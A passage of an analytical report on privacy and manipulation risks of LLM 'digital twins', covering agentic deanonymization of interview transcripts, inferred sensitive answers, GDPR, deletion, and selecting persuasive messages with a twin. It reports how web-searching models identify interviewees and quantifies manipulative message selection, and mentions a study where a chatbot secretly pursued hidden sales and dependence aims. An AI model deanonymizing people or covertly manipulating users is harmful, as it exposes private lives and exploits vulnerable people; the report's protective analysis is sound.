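Someone might read that interview after a leak, or extract it by questioning the twin. A twin of the kind Park and colleagues built has the interview in its prompt, so anyone who can ask it open questions can probably get it to repeat much of what the teacher said. Even if the file doesn't contain his name, a reader may work out who he is. A user could also ask the twin about something he never discussed, such as whether he has considered seeing a psychiatrist. The model might deduce the right answer, or it might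 give a wrong one that an insurer or employer treats as his own.

Encryption and passwords protect against leaks, but they don't stop people with permission to use the twin from producing deduced or false answers with it.

### Identifying people from anonymous transcripts

Park and colleagues replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more about them. Language models that can search the web have since made these risks more serious.

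In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details removed, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which mentioned published work. A model with web search found the publication in six cases. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. In several cases, the identifying details had come out in response to the AI interviewer's follow-up questions, which are also what makes an interview useful for building a twin.

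Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches, but the dataset doesn't include the real names needed to confirm them. They therefore wrote 822 synthetic interviews using public information about real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum. The five best model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% of cases without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Six of the set-ups were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence, so an attacker could discard the less confident guesses.

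All of these people had put information about themselves online, so the results overstate the risk for someone with little public presence. But the synthetic interviewees spoke only about 800 words each, mostly about work, while Park's participants spoke about eight times as many, on subjects including their childhoods and families. Identifying someone may not require a public profile under their real name either. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for matching people across two collections of pseudonymous text, which could in principle link an interview to an anonymous forum account.

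Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 of the synthetic interviews. Each of these had been identified from the original text by at least one of 12 model set-ups.

| Defence | Identified, average of 12 set-ups | Identified by the most successful set-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Mask names and paraphrase the rest | 45.9% | 65.7% |
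| Remove passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| Replace personal details with false ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Instruct the model not to identify anyone | 21.6% | 58.0% |

The last column matters more because an attacker can choose the model. Masking names does little because a job, a project and a date can together identify someone. Adding false details works better, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors, and a twin built from a falsified interview would not represent the person interviewed. Instructing the model not to identify anyone gives the lowest average, but an attacker would leave that instruction out.

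### Answers the person never gave

In interviews, people often imply answers they never state, including on sensitive subjects. For 200 participants, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 check whether the person had stated or implied their answer to each GSS question in the interview. Participants stated only 2% of their answers to questions about political attitudes and votes, but stated or implied 26%. For example, one participant described themselves as very liberal, which gave a basis for guessing their view on the death penalty. The interviews gave some basis for answering 84% of the personality questions about neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel low.

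The twins were still about five percentage points more accurate than simulations built from demographics on questions where Opus 5.5 found neither a statement nor a clear implication of the participant's answer. A participant therefore can't reliably keep an opinion private by not mentioning it, and an editor may not be able to keep it private by removing every passage about it.

Many of the deductions will be wrong. Even with both an interview and a survey, the twins answered 27% of GSS questions incorrectly, and the error rate can be much higher among people flagged for a rare trait. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants have a secret gambling problem. If the twins detect 80% of these cases and wrongly flag 10% of the other participants, they will flag 40 people who have a problem and 95 who don't, so an insurer that turned away everyone flagged would be wrong about seven in ten of them.

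The name "digital twin" may encourage such trust. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, trace the name to engineering, where a turbine's twin constantly receives measurements from the turbine and engineers can check the twin's predictions. A car's dashboard display meets that standard. A static 3D model doesn't, however precise it is, and a language model with one old interview in its prompt is closer to the static model. Annoni and colleagues object to the term altogether. Their objection is reasonable for products that claim to preserve a dead relative's essence, but in research the name matters less than whether someone has checked the twin's answers against the person's.

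### How little material a twin needs

Park's twins predicted GSS answers almost as well from a random fifth of each interview, or from a bullet-point summary, as from the whole transcript. A fifth of the interview kept about three-quarters of the full transcript's advantage over demographics alone, and a summary kept about nine-tenths. The correlation between predicted and real personality scores fell only slightly, from 0.83 with full transcripts to 0.80 with the shortened interviews and 0.82 with the summaries.

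This helps with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect and keep no more personal data than it needs. A panel could interview people for half an hour instead of two hours, or delete the recording and transcript once it had a summary. A summary still carries a privacy risk, however, because it drops the person's phrasing but keeps the sensitive facts, such as the teacher's grief and insomnia.

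The same result makes it easier to build a twin of someone without their permission. A fifth of an average interview is about 1,300 words, which many people exceed in one long conversation with a chatbot. That conversation might be a poorer source, because a random fifth of a life-story interview covers many subjects. A 1,300-word conversation about a broken boiler would reveal little about someone's politics. But a company with months of someone's conversations would have enough text on a wide range of subjects.

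Some companies already build twins without interviewing people. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises "anonymized" twins based on the behaviour, interests and demographics of more than 150 million American adults. In September 2026, the British MP Chi Onwurah proposed in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* to ban creating a digital twin of anyone without their explicit consent, with possible exemptions for educational research and for the dead. Such a law could restrain companies, but it would be hard to enforce against someone at home who builds a twin by pasting a former partner's messages into a prompt.

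### What people have agreed to

Park and colleagues have not released their interviews or twins, and participants consented only to academic use. Participants can withdraw, and Stanford promised that for 25 years after the study it would remove their data on request, as far as it can. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, participants can also check a log of how researchers use their twins. Park compares a twin to genomic data and thinks it should belong to the person it represents.

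Park's company, Simile, therefore needs other people's data. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of the polling company's panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, which Gallup and Simile use to build twins. They promise never to present simulated answers as human ones, but they don't explain what the interviewees agreed to or how they can withdraw, and neither does Simile's home page, which is written for business customers. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI*, an investor's account, describes a Simile programme for the pharmacy chain CVS that draws on 2.9 million "consented responses" from more than 400,000 people. That phrase doesn't make clear whether these people agreed to have twins made of them or only to answer a customer survey.

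Other polling companies mention AI in their terms. YouGov sells access to twins that each represent a real member of its panel. According to its *Our approach to Artificial Intelligence*, members learn about its use of AI from their contract, a privacy notice and, where appropriate, notices shown when they are relevant. Ipsos explicitly lists the "creation of synthetic data and digital twins" among its purposes for sharing panel members' data with AI suppliers, but few people read such lists. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, observed that many people click "I agree" on any statement a website shows them, and argued that the law should also protect them from uses they have agreed to.

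Toubia and colleagues published the Twin-2K-500 data for anyone to download. The files include each participant's religion, political party, income and answers to questionnaires on depression and anxiety. They give a region rather than an address, but someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might recognise their record from age, religion, job status and household size, and then read their answers about depression.

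Participants and those who collect their data can also understand consent differently. When Li reported the identified scientists to Anthropic, the company replied that participants had agreed to publication of their raw transcripts, and called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet its interviewer had assured members of the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them. Participants also cannot consent for the other people their data describes or quotes. The script that Park and colleagues used covers arrests of relatives and friends, and an archive of private messages contains the words of everyone who wrote to its owner.

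### Profiling and inferred data under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their health, finances, preferences or behaviour. A twin of the teacher closely fits that definition. Profiling is lawful if the organisation has a legal basis for it, such as consent, and informs the person. People can object to profiling, and if it is for direct marketing, the organisation then has to stop.

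Replacing the teacher's name with a code doesn't take his file outside the GDPR if someone could still identify him by means they are reasonably likely to use. A method that costs less than 50 cents per attempt is easy to describe that way, so cheap identification probably brings more transcripts under the law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment under which information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no such means, even if another organisation does. A company that received the coded file could then argue that it had no way to identify the teacher, though Wen and Li's results would weaken its case.

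Stricter rules cover data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or ethnic origin, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation needs the person's explicit consent or another specific exception to process such data. In 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice ruled that these rules also cover information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, which could reveal the person's sexual orientation.

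By the same reasoning, an interview could count as sensitive even if the teacher never named an illness, since a reader could deduce one from his sleeplessness and his worries about his heart. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, so it also covers false answers. It is hard to know where the protection ends, because a model can deduce something sensitive from almost any life story. The safest course for anyone building a twin is to ask for explicit consent that covers what the twin might infer as well as what the person says.

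The GDPR also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU Court of Justice treated the calculation of a credit score as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sold twins' answers to insurers.

### Deleting a twin

Withdrawing consent under the GDPR stops future use but does not make earlier use unlawful. The person can usually demand erasure too, unless erasure would seriously impair research.

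A prompt-based twin is fairly easy to delete because the language model was not trained on the teacher's interview. Once the holder erases the interview, the model can no longer answer as the teacher. But copies of the prompt may survive in backups or in the model supplier's logs, and the twin's past answers may survive in other people's spreadsheets. For a public dataset like Twin-2K-500, the builders can remove a record from their own site but can't delete copies that others have downloaded.

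Fine-tuning puts information about people into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If a model was fine-tuned on one person's messages, the holder can delete that model. But Park and colleagues fine-tuned on hundreds of people at a time, and each participant's answers helped train four of their five versions of the model. To remove one person completely, they would have to retrain those four without that person's data. Some faster methods are meant to remove a person's information from a trained model, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge case by case.

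### What population simulators avoid

A population simulator also depends on people's data, but it doesn't need a file on the user. A tester can use published survey results and invented people to estimate how many bereaved customers the insurance chatbot would frighten into buying. If the simulator leaked, it would reveal nothing about the teacher's father, and nobody could mistake its answers for the teacher's own.

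This protection is weaker for some designs. A panel of twins has all the risks of its members' files, and Lee and colleagues started from individual people's records to build their personas. Figures for a very small group can expose its members. The underlying language model may also have information about real people, as did the models that named interviewees without a web search.

Population simulators can harm people who never supplied any data. If a simulation showed that recently bereaved people accept high prices, a company could charge all of them more, including those who had refused every survey. Data-protection law does little to restrict the finding, since a statistic about bereaved people is not personal data about any one of them. The law becomes relevant when the company works out that a particular customer is bereaved and applies the finding to him.

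### Safeguards and what they leave exposed

The teacher could keep his twin on his own computer. This is technically plausible, since Kinzinger and Hartmann built theirs with models that run on a single graphics processor. An auditor would send him the test and receive only the result, so there would be no central collection of interviews to steal. A thief or a relative could still get into the computer, and an insurer could offer a discount to customers who share their twins. The test would also leak private information if the chatbot runs on the insurer's servers, because the twin has to talk to it. A realistic twin of the teacher would tell the chatbot about his father, just as he did. To prevent this, the insurer would have to let auditors run the chatbot somewhere the insurer could not observe.

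Storing twins with their owners also makes them less reliable as evidence. A man seeking a refund could edit his twin's file to make the twin more anxious. If he had already deposited a digital fingerprint of the file with the regulator, it would show any later change without revealing the contents, but few people would do this before they had a dispute.

Deleting a file soon after use limits how long it is at risk. A regulator could interview the teacher after he complained, run the test and delete everything within a month. But if the insurer appealed, nobody could repeat the test or check the interview for mistakes. An interview held after the purchase would also include his regret, which might make the twin more reluctant to buy than he was at the time. The insurer might still have its own record of the conversation.

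An auditor could also keep the twin and release only a verdict on whether the chatbot manipulated the person. Only the auditor would then see the interview, but the auditor's collection would become an attractive target for attackers. The verdict can also reveal private information. If the chatbot's only questionable sentence concerned illness, a finding that it swayed the person shows that he is afraid of illness. Repeated tests reveal more. Twenty yes-or-no verdicts have $2^{20}$ possible combinations, or about a million, enough in principle to give each person in a large city a different profile. The auditor therefore has to limit both the number of tests and the detail of each result.

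For a panel, deliberate errors can protect each member. Suppose 500 people keep their twins at home, and each device reports whether the pitch swayed its twin but reverses the verdict at random a quarter of the time. If $y$ is the share of devices that report yes, the auditor can estimate the true share as

$$\hat q=\frac{y-0.25}{0.5}$$

If the pitch swayed 30% of the twins, about 40% of the devices will report yes, and the formula recovers the 30% from that figure. Only 56% of the yes reports will be true, so any one of them reveals little about the device's owner. The method also makes the estimate less precise, raising the standard error from about 2.0 percentage points to 4.4. It cannot settle the teacher's complaint, because the auditor would need to know the verdict of the teacher's own twin.

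## How a twin could be used to manipulate the person it models

The verdict that would settle the teacher's complaint would also be useful to the insurer's sales team. If a twin could predict which messages would frighten him into buying a policy, an auditor and a seller could both use it to calculate the predicted effect of each message compared with a baseline. The auditor would then block the messages with the largest effects to protect him, while the seller would send them.

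*LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes having a separate model oversee a conversation to counter manipulation while leaving the decision to the user. With access to the teacher's twin, such a model could warn him that a sentence was likely to work on his grief. A seller with a copy of the twin could test sentences on it before using them, which would also make the influence harder to notice. A seller who tries three approaches in person gives the teacher three chances to become suspicious, but if the first two fail on the twin, the teacher never sees them.

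### How much selection could add

Suppose a seller writes $n$ messages and sends the teacher the one with the largest predicted effect on him. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the messages' real effects on him, and $r$ the correlation between those effects and the twin's predictions. Compared with sending a message at random, the expected gain is

$$r\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 messages, $m_n$ is about 2.5, so the chosen message's predicted effect is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average prediction. Its real effect is above average only to the extent that the predictions are right, which is why the formula multiplies by $r$.

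| Messages compared | Gain if $r=0.2$ | Gain if $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 σ | 0.34 σ |
| 10 | 0.31 σ | 0.92 σ |
| 100 | 0.50 σ | 1.50 σ |
| 1,000 | 0.65 σ | 1.94 σ |

If the messages' effects on the teacher's chance of buying had a standard deviation of four percentage points, choosing the best of 100 would raise that chance by two points at $r=0.2$ and six points at $r=0.6$.

The formula assumes that predicted and real effects follow a joint normal distribution and that the messages are independent. A hundred rewordings of one appeal to fear would have similar effects, so they would give the seller much less to choose from than a hundred different appeals. The formula also assumes that predictions are as reliable for messages with extreme predicted effects as for ordinary ones, but a message may rank first because the twin exaggerates its effect.

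The two values of $r$ in the table are close to correlations from survey research. Peng and colleagues found about 0.2 on unfamiliar questions, and Kinzinger and Hartmann found up to 0.59 on questions that mostly concerned people's circumstances. But those studies compared different people's answers to the same question, whereas the formula requires comparing the effects of different messages on the same person. Those effects are hard to measure because hearing one sales pitch can change how someone responds to the next, so $r$ is largely unknown.

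*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how the beliefs of 1,035 people in the United States and Britain changed after they asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as promoting paid products or making the user more dependent on it. Four language models then predicted each person's final belief from the conversation and their initial belief. The correlation between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics, personality and values made almost no difference for three of the models and raised the fourth's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42.

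These correlations still compare different people, each of whom had one conversation. The models had also read the person's replies, which a seller choosing an opening message would not have. The person's starting belief may also account for some of the correlation, since someone who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can move up by at most 5 points.

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and mark the comments that change their minds, so the forum records how each person responded to several messages. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used people's earlier posts to predict which comments would succeed. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding a profile of the user raised AUC only from 0.65 to 0.68 with Llama-3.3-70B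 and lowered it slightly with GPT-4o mini, even though the users had written hundreds of earlier posts and comments on average. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a somewhat larger gain in debates, from 0.605 to 0.669, when the simulated user had a persona.

### When a seller knows what will tempt the buyer

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a platform knows more than its users about what will tempt them. In the paper's economic model, the platform offers a user one of several products at a time. Each product is either good, worth 1 to the user, or bad, worth 0, and the user can find out which only by using it.

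Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that they seem good at first, like a mobile game with impressive graphics and easy early levels. The user gets no bad news about such a product until the gloss wears off, which happens at a rate $\rho$. After that, bad news eventually arrives. Good products never produce bad news, so the longer the user goes without any, the more confident they become in the product. The platform sets the price equal to the user's current estimate of the chance that the product is good.

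Without AI, the platform has the same information as the user. It offers the product the user trusts most until bad news about it arrives, then offers the next most trusted. With AI, the platform can work out from the behaviour of similar people which products are glossy for this user. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the user doesn't realise the platform can do this, and so learns nothing from its choice of what to offer.

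Suppose the user gives each of two products a 50% chance of being good, and half of all bad products, but no good ones, are glossy. The platform can tell that product A is glossy and product B is not, so A is certainly bad and B has a two-thirds chance of being good. If gloss lasts for years, the platform earns more by offering A, because no bad news will interrupt sales, whereas B has a one-in-three chance of disappointing the user. As the user's confidence in A grows, its price can rise from 0.50 towards 0.67. If gloss wears off within days, the user will soon discover that A is bad, so the platform does better by offering B.

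In this model, more data therefore helps users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived, while the platform's profits rise in both cases. When gloss is long-lived, offering more products can also make users worse off. If users think the products are about equally promising, each extra product gives the platform another chance to find a glossy one.

The harm depends on users not understanding the platform's advantage. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that users who did could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, which would make the advantage useless. Real users are probably somewhere in between, suspicious of some offers and unaware of why they received others.

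Insurance seems especially likely to keep its gloss for a long time, since the teacher may not discover that his second policy is useless until he makes a claim. But the platform in the model learns from similar customers, so it doesn't need a twin. A twin would matter for products or sentences that appeal to the teacher for reasons few other customers share.

### Evidence on personalised persuasion

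Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive personal information makes a language model. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls such information decisive and credits it with raising the odds of persuasion by 81.2% in a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues. But *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment as pitting GPT-4 with demographic information against human debaters, so the figure may include other advantages that GPT-4 had over people.

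Personalisation had a much smaller effect in a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tested personalisation by giving the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included personal data, and using the data to choose between possible replies. A typical conversation moved people by about nine points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

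The researchers also tested selection by training a model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot sent the reply with the highest predicted effect out of at least 12 candidates. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for frontier ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the frontier models' candidates were too similar, which means a small $\sigma$ in the selection formula. All the candidates in a conversation also followed the same persuasion strategy, so choosing between strategies might add more.

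Meguellati and colleagues found that AI-written ads tailored to readers' personalities did about as well as human-written ads, receiving 51.1% of preferences. AI-written ads that used general principles, such as appeals to authority, received 59.1% of preferences against human-written ads. Both experiments compared AI-written ads with human-written ones, so they don't show how much the tailoring added. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared personalised with generic appeals for donations, and the personalised ones raised more money in only one of two experiments.

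Generic messages are also becoming harder to improve on. In two experiments with seven models, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that conversations with the models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. A seller can get much of that persuasive effect without knowing anything about the buyer.

### Why short profiles may not settle the question

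On this evidence, a twin would probably add little to a good generic pitch for most people. But the small average gain could include a large effect on a few vulnerable users. The profiles that Hackenburg and colleagues used contained an opinion, the reasons for it and nine facts about demographics and politics. They didn't cover events such as a father's death, and persuasion may affect a political opinion differently from a decision to buy something out of fear.

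The Reddit results suggest that richer data do not guarantee better predictions. The information that matters may be the person's state during the conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, participants rated it 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole study, they moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had the measurements and 12 of 46 when it did not. But the chatbot with the measurements was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it, which may explain some of the difference. If larger studies confirm the result, a twin built from an old interview would lack some of the information most useful to a manipulator.

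Long-term use might also matter, though the evidence is indirect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Personalisation affected how they shared information and sought advice, but the study did not test whether it made the chatbot better at selling or persuading.

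A chatbot with months of stored conversations poses a similar risk, so banning only models called digital twins would not be enough.

### Choosing messages for groups

A population simulator can also select messages, but it selects those with the largest average effect on a group. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), for example, two language models compete for the approval of 20 simulated people with different personas. Each simulated person comments on the competing messages and chooses one.

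Average reactions can be much easier to predict than individual ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), an earlier version of the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people rated how seriously different ways of targeting advertisements violated their privacy. The twins' ratings barely correlated with those of the people they represented, but the average ratings put the practices in nearly the same order for twins and people, with a rank correlation of 0.88. An advertiser could use that order to choose the kind of tracking that people mind least. The twins that predicted smokers' ratings were also useful for choosing messages. When Han and colleagues used them to pick the best of 124, people's ratings of the chosen messages averaged within half a point of the ratings for the best possible choices.

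For a seller, a population simulator may therefore be the better tool. Hewitt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real average effects in survey experiments. If a simulator predicted the average effects of sales messages as accurately, using the message it ranked highest out of 100 would gain about 2.1 standard deviations of those average effects. A twin with $r=0.2$ would gain half a standard deviation of the effects on its own person. It would beat the simulator only if messages' effects on that person varied more than four times as much as their average effects. At $r=0.6$, about 1.4 times as much would be enough. The simulator's correlation would probably be lower than 0.85 for sales messages, because those experiments covered many subjects and variants of one sales pitch would be harder to rank.

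A message chosen for a group can harm far more people, but journalists, regulators and other customers can also read it. If a seller writes a message for the teacher alone, the teacher may be the only person who ever has a chance to object.

### Safeguards on use

Limiting queries to a twin would offer only weak protection. A seller who could compare only ten messages would keep 61% of the gain from comparing 100, and one who could compare only two would keep 22%. An auditor might need hundreds of conversations to test a chatbot properly, so a strict limit could prevent the audit and still leave the seller with a useful tool.

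Replacing numerical predictions with warnings would not help much if the seller could see them, because the seller could choose a message that triggers a warning. Suppose a protective service flags the 10% of messages with the largest predicted effects. A seller who sent a flagged message would gain about $1.75\,r\sigma$, or 70% of the gain from choosing the best of 100.

So it matters more who receives the results. An independent auditor could hold the twin and send its warnings only to the person or a regulator. If the person kept the twin, as the teacher might on his own computer, the seller would again have no access. But the software's maker should not earn commission on what the person buys.

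Sellers need some feedback to fix a manipulative chatbot. An auditor could give them a panel's results by type of customer without revealing the result for any individual, as long as the auditor limited how often a seller could resubmit revised messages.

A ban on using twins to select messages would also cover companies that build their own twins. It would need an exception for people who ask for this help, such as smokers who want a health service to choose the messages most likely to help them quit. Proving a violation would be difficult, but a regulator could inspect the company's records for sales messages it had tested on twins. The regulator could also use an independently built twin to compare the messages the company sent with those it discarded. If the sent messages consistently had larger predicted effects, that would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because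 a company that kept whatever sold best in ordinary experiments might produce the same pattern.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest broader policies, including limiting data collection, telling users more about how companies use their data, and supporting competitors that commit to different practices. The study by Wei and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that disclosure is enough. After participants learned about the sensors, the chatbot's advantage in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but the study found no clear evidence that the sensors' effect on people's opinions had changed. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so participants' growing familiarity with the chatbot could also have affected the ratings.

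### Whether an inaccurate twin is safe

A seller can profit from a twin that is far too inaccurate to serve as a judge, as long as its predictions have some correlation with the person's real reactions. At a correlation of $r=0.2$, using the twin to choose the best of 100 messages still improves the reaction by half a standard deviation on average. A seller with thousands of customers can ignore the individual mistakes, but a judge can't. If an auditor used the same twin to flag the most influential tenth of messages, only about 17% of the flagged messages would really belong in that tenth, compared with 10% for random flagging. At $r=0.6$, the figure would be about 39%.

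Inflated effect sizes are also a much bigger problem for an auditor than for a seller. If a twin overestimates every effect fivefold, an auditor may condemn harmless messages, but a seller will still choose the same message. The seller can also improve the twin by checking which messages lead to purchases. So a failed validation test is a reason not to use a twin as evidence, but the twin may still be unsafe to share.

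A twin's errors about a person can hurt the seller as well as that person. In both experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A seller who noticed this could go back to a generic pitch, but a person wrongly presumed to fear an illness might be distressed by a message about it even if they bought nothing.
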